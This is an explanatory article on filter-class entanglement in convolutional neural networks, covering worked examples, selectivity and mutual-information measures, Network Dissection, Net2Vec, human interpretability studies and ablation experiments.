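# Filter-Class Entanglement in Convolutional Networks and Methods for Aligning Filters with Classes or Object Parts

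## What it means for filters and classes to be entangled

Filter-class entanglement is the many-to-many relationship between the filters in a convolutional neural network (CNN) and the classes it is trained to recognize. Filters are learned pattern detectors, arranged in layers, that the network uses to classify an image. In a trained network, one filter usually responds to images of several classes, and the score for one class usually depends on many filters. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* and argued that this entanglement is among the most important obstacles to interpreting CNNs. Some methods reduce it by adding a constraint during training so that filters align with classes or object parts. Others separate the mixed filters of a network that has already been trained.

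### From an image to class scores

The network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three, that slides over this grid. At each position the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where that patch of the image resembles the pattern in the weights. A rectifier (ReLU) then replaces every negative sum with zero.

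The resulting grid of activations is the filter's feature map, which forms one channel of the next layer's input. Filters in the next layer slide over all the channels at once, so they can detect combinations of earlier patterns. Early layers tend to detect edges and textures, while deeper layers tend to detect parts and whole objects. The grid usually shrinks in deeper layers. The network studied in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) reduces a 227 by 227 pixel image to a 6 by 6 grid for each of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer.

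Many classifiers then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average and so leaves one number per filter. A linear classifier turns these numbers into class scores. If a(k) is the average activation of filter k, w(c, k) the weight that connects filter k to class c, and b(c) a constant for that class, then

score(c) = b(c) + w(c, 1)·a(1) + w(c, 2)·a(2) + … + w(c, K)·a(K)

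where K is the number of filters. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Take an invented network with three classes (car, truck, dog) and four filters in its last convolutional layer. Filter 1 detects wheels, filter 2 a sloping windscreen, filter 3 a cargo bed and filter 4 a dog's ear. The constants are all zero, and the classifier has these weights:

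| Class | Filter 1 (wheel) | Filter 2 (windscreen) | Filter 3 (cargo bed) | Filter 4 (dog's ear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Truck | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dog | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Suppose each feature map is a 2 by 2 grid and the input is a photograph of a car. Filter 1 gives 4 in both bottom cells, where the wheels are, and 0 in the top cells, so its average is 2. Filter 2 gives 4 in one top cell and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 1. The other two filters give 0 everywhere. The score for car is then 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, the score for truck is 1×2 − 1×1 = 1, and the score for dog is −2 − 1 = −3. After the softmax, car has a probability of about 95 per cent.

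In this network, a person can see from the arithmetic how the decision was made. The wheel filter added the same amount to the car and truck scores, so it ruled out the dog, but the windscreen filter separated the two vehicles. This explanation is possible only if we know what each filter detects, which ordinary training does not ensure. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce classification errors on labelled images. Of two networks with the same error, one may recognise trucks with a single dedicated filter and the other with forty filters that each help a little, and the training procedure does not favour either.

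### One class per filter, shared filters and full mixing

A second kind of table makes the entanglement visible. It has the same rows and columns, but each entry is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely a filter is related to a class. Here are three invented cases, with the entries for filters 1 to 4 in order:

| Class | One class per filter | Some sharing | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
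| Truck | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 |
| Dog | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 |

With one class per filter, any strong activation identifies a class. (The match is not quite one-to-one, because there are more filters than classes and the dog class has two.) The middle case is the network from the car example, where a wheel could indicate either of two classes. In the fully mixed case, a strong response from filter 2 is mild evidence for a truck and little else, and explaining a "truck" prediction requires accounting for all four filters together.

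Liang and colleagues call filters ideally class-specific if there is a table of this form, with a single 1 in every column and zeros elsewhere, such that blocking each filter for all the classes marked 0 makes little difference to classification. They treat this ideal as a goal to approach and doubt that it can hold strictly, because several classes often share a high-level feature. Their training method learns the table as a set of gates, and their mutual information score summarizes a layer's filter-class links in one number.

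### Sharing, mixing and spreading

Tables like these can look equally crowded for different reasons. The mildest is that the classes have something in common. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a filter that detects only wheels will respond to both. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found an example in AlexNet, an early and much-studied CNN. One filter in its last convolutional layer appeared to detect the torsos of pastoral animals, and it helped the network recognise sheep, cows and horses. This filter is entangled with three classes but still has one meaning, which a person can describe in a few words.

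A polysemantic filter, by contrast, responds to several unrelated things, such as wheels and dogs' ears, so its activation is ambiguous even to someone who knows everything it can detect. A filter can also mix different parts of a single class. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes filters that fire for both the head and the tail of an object. If such a filter fired only for dogs, a filter-class table would show it as perfectly specific and would not reveal the mixing.

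Whether two triggers are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. A filter that fires for wheels and for dogs' eyes may simply detect dark discs, and Fong and Vedaldi note that people may or may not be able to interpret what a filter's triggers have in common. People usually guess a filter's meaning by looking at the few images that activate it most, but this is weak evidence. Agrawal and colleagues point out that even if a filter's top ten images are all cats, they don't show how the filter responds to other images of cats.

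Spreading, where one class or concept needs many filters, concerns the rows of the table. Agrawal and colleagues looked for "grandmother cells", filters that fire strongly on all members of a class and on nothing else, among the 256 filters of their network's last convolutional layer. Only a few of the 20 object classes in the PASCAL dataset had filters that came close, among them bicycle, person, car and cat. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on growing subsets of filters, adding the most important first, and counted how many were needed to reach 90 per cent of the accuracy obtained with all 256. Most classes needed around 30 to 40 filters, but people needed only 15 and cats 20, while cows and sofas needed 100.

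A class can rely on many filters that few other classes use. When the same researchers listed the 50 most discriminative filters for each class, the lists overlapped little, although related classes were more likely to share filters. However, the lists rank filters by the size of their classifier weights, so they leave out filters that respond to a class but have small weights for it.

Fong and Vedaldi tested a wider set of concepts with BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes. For each concept, they compared the best single filter with a learned weighted sum of all the filters in a layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted sum did at least as well at telling whether the concept was present for 88 per cent of concepts, and at outlining it for 76 per cent. The exceptions were mostly concepts with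 very few training images or very small objects, so they are better evidence that the weights were hard to fit than that perfect single-concept filters exist.

### Superposition as a cause of mixing

Fong and Vedaldi also argue that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts to represent in a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, while BRODEN alone contains 1,197 concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to make the general point that when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

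Superposition is the hypothesis that networks get round this limit by giving features overlapping directions in activation space. If each channel is an axis, a layer with two channels has room for only two directions at right angles. A third feature must therefore overlap with at least one of the others, and reading any overlapping feature picks up some interference from those it overlaps with. This works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

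Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The number is +1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A rectifier on the number recovers the first feature, and a rectifier on its negative recovers the second. The code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature independently occurs in 5 per cent of images, this happens in one of every 400 images on average. The expected squared error is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, against 0.05 for a code that stores one feature perfectly and ignores the other. A linear readout does much worse and can recover at most half of the variance of either feature. The example illustrates the trade-off, but it should not be read as a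 description of the last convolutional layer of a CNN, which usually has no negative activations and feeds a linear classifier.

Superposition is only one possible cause of mixing. Shi and colleagues describe a layer with two channels and two features in which one channel carries the sum of the features and the other their difference (up to a scale factor). Both channels are polysemantic even though there is a channel available for each feature, and simple arithmetic recovers the features exactly. Mixing can also arise by accident. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues that traced it to regularisation (a penalty added in training) or to noise in the activations. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network. The cause matters for disentangling because, under superposition, a layer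 of the same width must drop some features to give each remaining one its own channel, whereas accidental mixing might be undone without losing anything.

### Classes and parts

Researchers have tried to simplify the links between filters and classes in two ways. Some align filters with classes, so that a given filter fires only for dogs, for example. Others align filters with object parts, so that a filter fires for a dog's ear, at the ear's location. A filter for dogs mostly repeats the label that the network has to produce, one step early, whereas a filter for dogs' ears provides a reason for the label that a person can check against the photograph.

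The two kinds of alignment are independent. The wheel filter matches a part but belongs to two classes, while the head-and-tail filter belongs to one class but doesn't match any single part. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) aims for both kinds, with filters that are activated by only one category and respond in a single region of the feature map. Class labels are enough to check whether a filter responds to only one category, but checking whether it matches a part, such as an ear, requires someone to identify where that part is in the images.

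### Whether to disentangle at all

One practical reason to want simpler links between filters and classes is that accuracy figures do not reveal every error. Zhang and Zhu describe a network trained to tell whether the person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, barely changed the network's score, because it had learned to use other facial features that tended to accompany lipstick in the training images. Filters with clear meanings would make such a shortcut easier to spot. They could also help where a prediction alone is not enough. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mammography, where clinicians need to see diagnostic features before they can trust a prediction.

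Another motive for separating filters by class is to make networks easier to repair. Removing filter 4 from the invented network would damage its recognition of dogs but have little effect on its recognition of vehicles, while removing any filter from the fully mixed version would affect recognition of all three classes. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) add that interpretations of polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that attackers can exploit such neurons to fool a network.

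An opposing view is that a distributed code is a good design. Ten filters that each represent one class can represent ten classes, but ten filters that are each on or off can form 1,024 patterns. Agrawal and colleagues thought their finding of a distributed code was consistent with evidence that CNN features transfer well to new datasets and tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says polysemantic neurons are "not necessarily a training failure", though it allows that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. Räuker and colleagues mention an observation that single-meaning neurons tended to become polysemantic during training, and suggest as a hypothesis that mixing helps performance. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that mixing can be a stable outcome of training without being necessary for performance.

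Defenders of distributed codes can also argue that understanding a network does not require one meaning per filter. Fong and Vedaldi treated the weights learned for each concept as a vector with one entry per filter, and found that the geometry of these vectors reflected the concepts' meanings. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the task was to outline the concept, and "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky". The analyst leaves the network unchanged and interprets combinations of filters, but each interpretation involves the whole layer, and someone must choose the concepts and label images for them beforehand.

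A strict one-to-one code is impossible when a layer has fewer filters than there are classes. For the ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes, Liang and colleagues used a network with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. With one class per filter, at least 488 classes would have had no filter. Their method therefore lets similar classes share filters, and training determines how many filters each class gets.

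## How the link between a filter and a class is measured

A filter can look closely tied to a class on one measure and loosely tied to it on another. The class selectivity index and the mutual information score need only each image's class label. Network Dissection and Net2Vec compare filters with labelled regions in images, so they can cover parts, textures and colours as well as whole objects. Researchers have also asked people to predict what makes a filter respond, mainly to test whether newer networks are easier to interpret.

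### The class selectivity index

The class selectivity index compares a filter's response to its preferred class with its response to everything else. The calculation takes the filter's average activation on each image and averages it over all the images of each class. If m(top) is the highest class average and m(rest) is the mean of the averages for the other classes, then

selectivity = (m(top) − m(rest)) / (m(top) + m(rest))

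Activations are never negative after a rectifier, so the index ranges from 0, for a filter whose average activation is the same for every class, to 1, for a filter that responds to only one class.

Because m(rest) averages over all the remaining classes, it dilutes a strong response to a second class. If a filter averages 1 for each of j classes and 0 for the others, its selectivity is (C − j)/(C + j − 2), where C is the total number of classes. A filter for two classes out of ten scores 0.8, but a filter for two classes out of 1,000 scores 0.998, and one for ten classes out of 1,000 still scores 0.98. On a dataset with as many classes as ImageNet, a filter can therefore respond strongly to a whole group of classes and still look almost perfectly selective.

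### The mutual information score

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Liang and colleagues apply it to a filter's average activation on an image, a(k), and a yes-or-no indicator, Y(c), for whether the image belongs to class c. The uncertainty about an indicator that is "yes" with probability p is its entropy, −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). If H(Y(c)) is the entropy before anyone looks at the filter and H(Y(c) | a(k)) is the average entropy that remains afterwards, then

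MI(k, c) = H(Y(c)) − H(Y(c) | a(k))

The score for a layer takes each filter's highest value over all the classes and averages these maxima over the filters:

MIS = mean over k of [max over c of MI(k, c)]

Mutual information calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Because activations are continuous, Liang and colleagues estimate the mutual information from a sample of images, using a routine in the scikit-learn software library.

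Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, and a filter's average activation is 1 on every image of a car or a truck and 0 on every other image. Its highest class average is 1 and the other nine average 1/9, so its selectivity is (1 − 1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 0.8.

The mutual information with "car" is the amount by which the filter reduces uncertainty about whether an image shows a car. One image in ten shows a car, so the entropy before looking at the filter is 0.1·ln 10 + 0.9·ln(10/9) = 0.325 nats. If the filter is inactive, as it is for 80 per cent of images, there is certainly no car. If it is active, the image is equally likely to show a car or a truck, and the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139 nats, so the mutual information is 0.325 − 0.139 = 0.186 nats. A filter that responded only to cars would remove all the uncertainty and score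 0.325 nats. Responding to a second class therefore lowers the filter's selectivity by a fifth but its mutual information by 43 per cent.

Other invented filters on the same ten classes bring out larger disagreements:

| Filter's behaviour | Selectivity | Highest mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Active for every image of one class | 1 | 0.325 |
| Active for every image of two classes | 0.80 | 0.186 |
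| Active for a tenth of the images of one class | 1 | 0.023 |
| Active for nine classes, silent for the tenth | 0.06 | 0.325 |

The filter that catches only a tenth of its class gets a perfect selectivity index because the index depends only on average activations. The images it misses greatly lower its mutual information. But mutual information is high for any reliable difference between the class and other images, so a filter that responds to everything except dogs scores as well as a perfect dog detector. The size of the difference doesn't matter either. A filter with an activation of exactly 1 for dogs and 0.9 for everything else would also have a mutual information of 0.325, but a selectivity index of only 0.05.

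Both measures describe the columns of the filter-class table but not its rows. They do not measure how many filters a class needs, and a layer in which every filter specialised in the same class would get the highest possible mutual information score.

### The ceiling of the mutual information score

The uncertainty that remains after looking at a filter cannot fall below zero, so MI(k, c) can never exceed H(Y(c)). With C equally common classes, the indicator is "yes" with probability 1/C, and the most that a perfect one-class filter can score is

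ceiling = (1/C)·ln C + (1 − 1/C)·ln(C/(C − 1))

This is also the upper limit for the whole layer, since an average cannot be larger than its largest term. For large C, the upper limit is close to (ln C + 1)/C. It shrinks as classes are added because each class becomes rarer, which leaves less uncertainty about whether an image belongs to it. The upper limit is 0.325 nats for 10 classes, 0.056 for 100, 0.031 for 200 and 0.008 for 1,000.

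Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PICNN*, give scores for ordinary ResNet-18 networks, a standard design of CNN, on three datasets. Dividing each score by its ceiling changes the picture considerably:

| Dataset | Classes | Score of standard network | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.191 | 0.325 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 36% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 32% |

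Raw scores cannot be compared directly between datasets with different numbers of classes. By raw score, filters are 19 times less class-specific on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but as a percentage of the maximum possible score, the gap is less than a factor of two. Comparing the percentages still requires some care, because the datasets also differ in task difficulty and in how similar their classes are.

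Unequal class sizes also make scores harder to compare. The maximum score is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for a class that makes up half of a dataset, and it is lower for rarer classes, so a filter for a common class can score higher than an equally precise filter for a rare one.

Some published scores exceed this ceiling. For ImageNet, Liang and colleagues report scores above 0.5, both for a standard ResNet-18 and for one trained to have class-specific filters. These scores are more than 60 times the formula's maximum for 1,000 balanced classes, and ImageNet's classes are too similar in size for imbalance to explain the difference. The scores therefore cannot be the quantity the formula defines. They may come from a different calculation or from an error in the estimate.

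### Overlap with labelled regions

Class labels cannot show whether a filter responds to the dog in a photograph or to the grass around it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored filters on how well their strongest activations outline a concept, and built the BRODEN collection for the purpose. They ran all the images through a network and found, for each filter, the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They then enlarged each feature map to the size of the labelled image and marked the pixels above the threshold. The score for filter k and concept c is the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked and labelled pixels:

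IoU(k, c) = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked, labelled or both

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels shared by the area a filter marks and the area a class occupies, divided by the total number of pixels the two areas cover together. Both totals run over all images that have a label of the same category, such as "object" or "texture". If a filter marks 100 pixels, a dog occupies 200 and the two areas share 60, the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25.

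Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share about 8 per cent of their pixels. When a filter exceeded the threshold for several concepts, they kept only the highest-scoring one. They summarized each layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning how many different concepts at least one filter detected. Changing the threshold changed the counts but left the ranking of the networks stable.

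Because the method keeps only the best label for each filter, a polysemantic filter can count as interpretable. A filter that responds to wheels and dogs' ears could pass as a wheel detector, and the results would omit its response to ears. A filter for a concept missing from BRODEN's vocabulary also gets a low score, however clear its meaning is.

The fixed threshold is harder for filters to pass when a concept covers a large area. BRODEN assigns one of eleven colours to every pixel, so each colour covers about 9 per cent of the pixels on average. A filter that marks 0.5 per cent of all pixels, all correctly, would have an IoU of about 0.005/0.09 = 0.055 with such a colour, which barely passes. If the colour covered more than an eighth of the pixels, the same filter would fail.

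Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels with human raters, using AlexNet trained on the scene dataset Places205. For each filter, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 filters had a human-written description that raters agreed with. For those filters, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because BRODEN has few labels for the simple patterns that filters detect there.

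### Rotating the axes of a layer

Bau and colleagues also tested whether a single filter's channel is easier to interpret than a random mixture of channels. Earlier work had suggested that it is not. If so, most directions in the activation space would correspond to concepts, and it would be no surprise to find some concepts on individual channels.

The researchers randomly rotated the 256 axes of the last convolutional layer in the same AlexNet. Each new channel was a weighted mixture of all the old ones, but the layer kept the same information. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Accuracy could not change, because the next layer can first undo the rotation.

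The drop is good evidence that ordinary training places some concepts on individual channels, at least in this layer. It also shows that accuracy doesn't measure how interpretable the channels are, since two networks that make identical predictions can differ greatly in their number of detectors. But the test doesn't show that each channel had only one meaning, because the count includes only each channel's first label.

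Bau and colleagues found that, among the networks of the time they compared, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

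Part of the ranking may reflect the number of filters, since a wider layer has more chances to match a concept. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 filters and simplifying the classifier produced many more detectors, though accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few new concepts. Width cannot explain the whole ranking, because VGG ranked above GoogLeNet with half as many filters in the layer.

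Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but considerably reduced its number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. Batch normalisation cannot be the dominant influence across architectures, because ResNet also uses it and still ranked first.

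### Learned combinations of filters

Network Dissection scores filters one at a time, whereas Net2Vec learns how to combine them. To outline a concept, Fong and Vedaldi apply the same 0.5 per cent threshold and calculate, for each position in the image,

M = σ(w(1)·t(1) + w(2)·t(2) + … + w(K)·t(K))

where t(k) is 1 if filter k is above its threshold at that position and 0 otherwise, and w(k) is a weight learned from labelled images. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the position counts as part of the concept if M exceeds 0.5. To tell whether the concept is present anywhere in an image, they replace t(k) with the filter's average activation and add a learned constant.

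The single-filter method is the special case where one filter has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0, so the two approaches use the same scale. Dividing the size of a filter's weight by the total size of all the weights measures how much a concept depends on that filter.

To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance at detecting a concept levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories, and by about 15 for scenes. Outlining a concept worked best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The figure for parts and materials is low partly because they were difficult to learn. Adding more filters made performance worse, which Fong and Vedaldi attributed to unstable training on concepts that are small or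 unlike the network's original training images.

They also counted how many concepts shared the same best-matching filter. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts when the task was to outline the concept, and a similar share were the best match for at least 30 when the task was to tell whether it was present. In most layers, many other filters were never the best match for any concept. Some sharing was inevitable because the procedure picks a best filter for every concept, however poor the match. In the last convolutional layer, for instance, 682 outlined concepts were assigned to 256 filters, an average of 2.7 each. The uneven distribution is therefore more informative than the sharing.

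Fong and Vedaldi found another problem with single filters when they measured overlap image by image. For concepts such as "dog" and "train", the best filter had zero overlap on many images that contained the concept, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. Network Dissection adds up pixels across the whole dataset before dividing, so a filter can overlap well with the concept in only a minority of images and still count as a detector.

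Net2Vec is limited because it trains a new classifier on top of the filters. If a combination of 50 filters identifies sheep, those filters contain information about sheep, but the network's own classifier may not use it in the same way. Finding out what the network relies on requires an intervention such as ablation. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses Network Dissection, Net2Vec and a 16-filter version of Net2Vec as baselines.

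### Human ratings of newer and larger models

Bau and colleagues' ranking suggested that better networks might have clearer filters. Larger networks might also need less superposition, because they have more channels. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with human raters on nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a much newer CNN with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Two were vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no convolutional filters in most of their layers.

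Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit (one channel, in a CNN) and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units from many layers, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the ViT trained on ImageNet were slightly harder to interpret. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but the more accurate models were not consistently easier or harder to interpret. For every model, artificial images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than photographs did.

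The score of 80 per cent also overstates how clear the units are, because the two new images were the most and least activating in the dataset. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme pairs. When the stronger image was at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, performance fell sharply with photographs and came close to guessing with artificial images. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but not much about how it usually behaves.

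This task measures how predictable a filter is, which is different from how specific it is to a class. A filter that responds to three breeds of dog could be very easy to predict, and so could a polysemantic filter if the nine examples included each of the things it responds to.

A later experiment raised doubts about the comparison between models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images carry little information about what the unit detects, so participants should have had to guess. Instead, they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32. They could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer.

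In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Colin and colleagues reversed that order by measuring from these baselines, with ViT-B/32 at 27 per cent above its baseline and ResNet-50 at 23. The correction covers only two models, so it doesn't show that scale helps after all. But it means we can conclude very little from differences of a few points between models in the 2023 study.

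Human ratings are expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, introduces a measure that correlates well with the existing ratings. Brendel Group's companion web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, calls it the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which is unrelated to mutual information. The score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of models, but this only weakly supports the ranking, because any bias in the human ratings could carry over to the score.

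Other automatic measures have shown larger differences between models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that interpretability varies strongly among common pretrained models and is usually lower in ViTs and in smaller, less accurate CNNs. The result for CNNs is closer to Bau and colleagues' ranking than to the flat human ratings. Both results could be right, since the methods define interpretability differently.

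Colin and colleagues later tested six vision transformers with tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The features were directions recovered by a sparse autoencoder, which splits mixed activations into a larger set of features, so the results don't apply directly to individual filters. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

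On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a ViT-B trained on labelled images scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) scored between 71 and 80, and descriptions of their features were also less consistent. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with ImageNet accuracy, but with only six models, the study could reliably detect only a very strong relationship.

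Models whose features responded in small, confined regions scored higher on the clicking task (rank correlation 0.91), the only relationship strong enough to detect. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual units, expecting those with a single clear peak in their activation map to be easier to interpret, but found no reliable link.

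## What happens when class-selective filters are removed, amplified or discouraged

A filter can respond strongly to a class without the network relying on it to recognise that class. For example, a filter in the last convolutional layer that fires only for dogs has a selectivity index of 1, but if its classifier weights are all zero, it has no effect on any prediction. Later filters can also duplicate or cancel out the response of a filter in an earlier layer. Correlations between filters and classes don't show whether the network relies on a filter, so researchers switch filters off, amplify them, or train networks with a reward or penalty for selectivity, and then check how the predictions change.

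In the invented network for cars, trucks and dogs, removing the wheel filter lowers the car photograph's score for car from 4 to 2. The score for truck also falls by 2, so car keeps its 3-point lead and its probability drops only from 95 to 91 per cent. Removing the windscreen filter instead leaves car and truck tied at 2 points each. The damage depends on which classes a filter separates, and on whether the remaining filters can separate them without it.

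### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the CNNs, they set a filter's whole feature map to zero and measured how much the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rose on test images. They compared this rise with the filter's class selectivity index.

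The networks did not depend mainly on selective filters, since removing those filters did not do the most damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the ImageNet network, selective filters were no more important than the rest. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

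Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective filters "may actually be harmful" to performance. They based this partly on batch normalisation, which usually helps networks but made the filters in their CIFAR-10 networks less selective. It also raised the filters' mutual information with the classes, which suggests that each filter carried some information about several classes. But batch normalisation changes much else about training, so its success is weak evidence against selectivity. The ablations don't show harm either, because removing a harmful filter should improve performance, and a filter whose removal does little damage is only unimportant.

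The same researchers had better evidence that relying heavily on a few filters goes with poor generalisation. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. When they removed more and more filters in random order, the five networks that generalised best lost less accuracy than the five that generalised worst. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels also lost more accuracy than networks trained on true labels. But these results concern how much a network depends on individual filters, and a network could have many selective filters without depending much on any one of them.

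Duplication is one possible reason for this. If five filters all detect dogs' ears, removing one of them will change little, even if the network needs ears to recognise dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object to removing filters one at a time for this reason. They cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the 2018 result for single units but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also concluded that interpretable units are not critical to generalisation. They linked this to how a unit's representation relates to those of the other units in its layer, which they could measure without class labels.

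### Damage to individual classes

Overall accuracy can hide severe damage to one class. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so in a dataset with 365 classes, a network could go from recognising every image of one class to recognising none and lose only 0.27 percentage points of overall accuracy.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the damage separately for each class. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a single filter that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls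 and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. Removing any one filter from the last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy by less than a point, but for more than half of the filters, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Judging a filter by the class its removal hurts most exaggerates the filter's importance somewhat, because some of the 365 classes are likely to do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by randomly rotating the layer's axes and removing the resulting mixtures of filters one at a time. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, this hurt the worst-hit class less than removing actual filters did, so chance cannot explain the whole effect.

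Removing more selective filters did more damage to the worst-hit class, but not more damage overall. The two sets of ablations are therefore compatible. Selectivity is a poor guide to a filter's importance for the average image, but a better guide to its importance for some particular class.

A filter's class selectivity is a less reliable guide to which class its removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from the filter's selectivity for every class, using three copies of AlexNet with different random starting weights. On two further copies, the classifier was right for 38 per cent of filters, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Predictions from the filter's overlap with labelled concepts, or from its correlation with the network's class probabilities, did about equally well. Some errors may be near misses, since a bed filter matters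 to both bedrooms and youth hostels.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the class-by-class approach to groups of filters. They used a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the filters by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell that class from all the others, scored so that guessing would give 50 per cent. They ranked the filters on training images, then tested the effect of removing groups on new ones.

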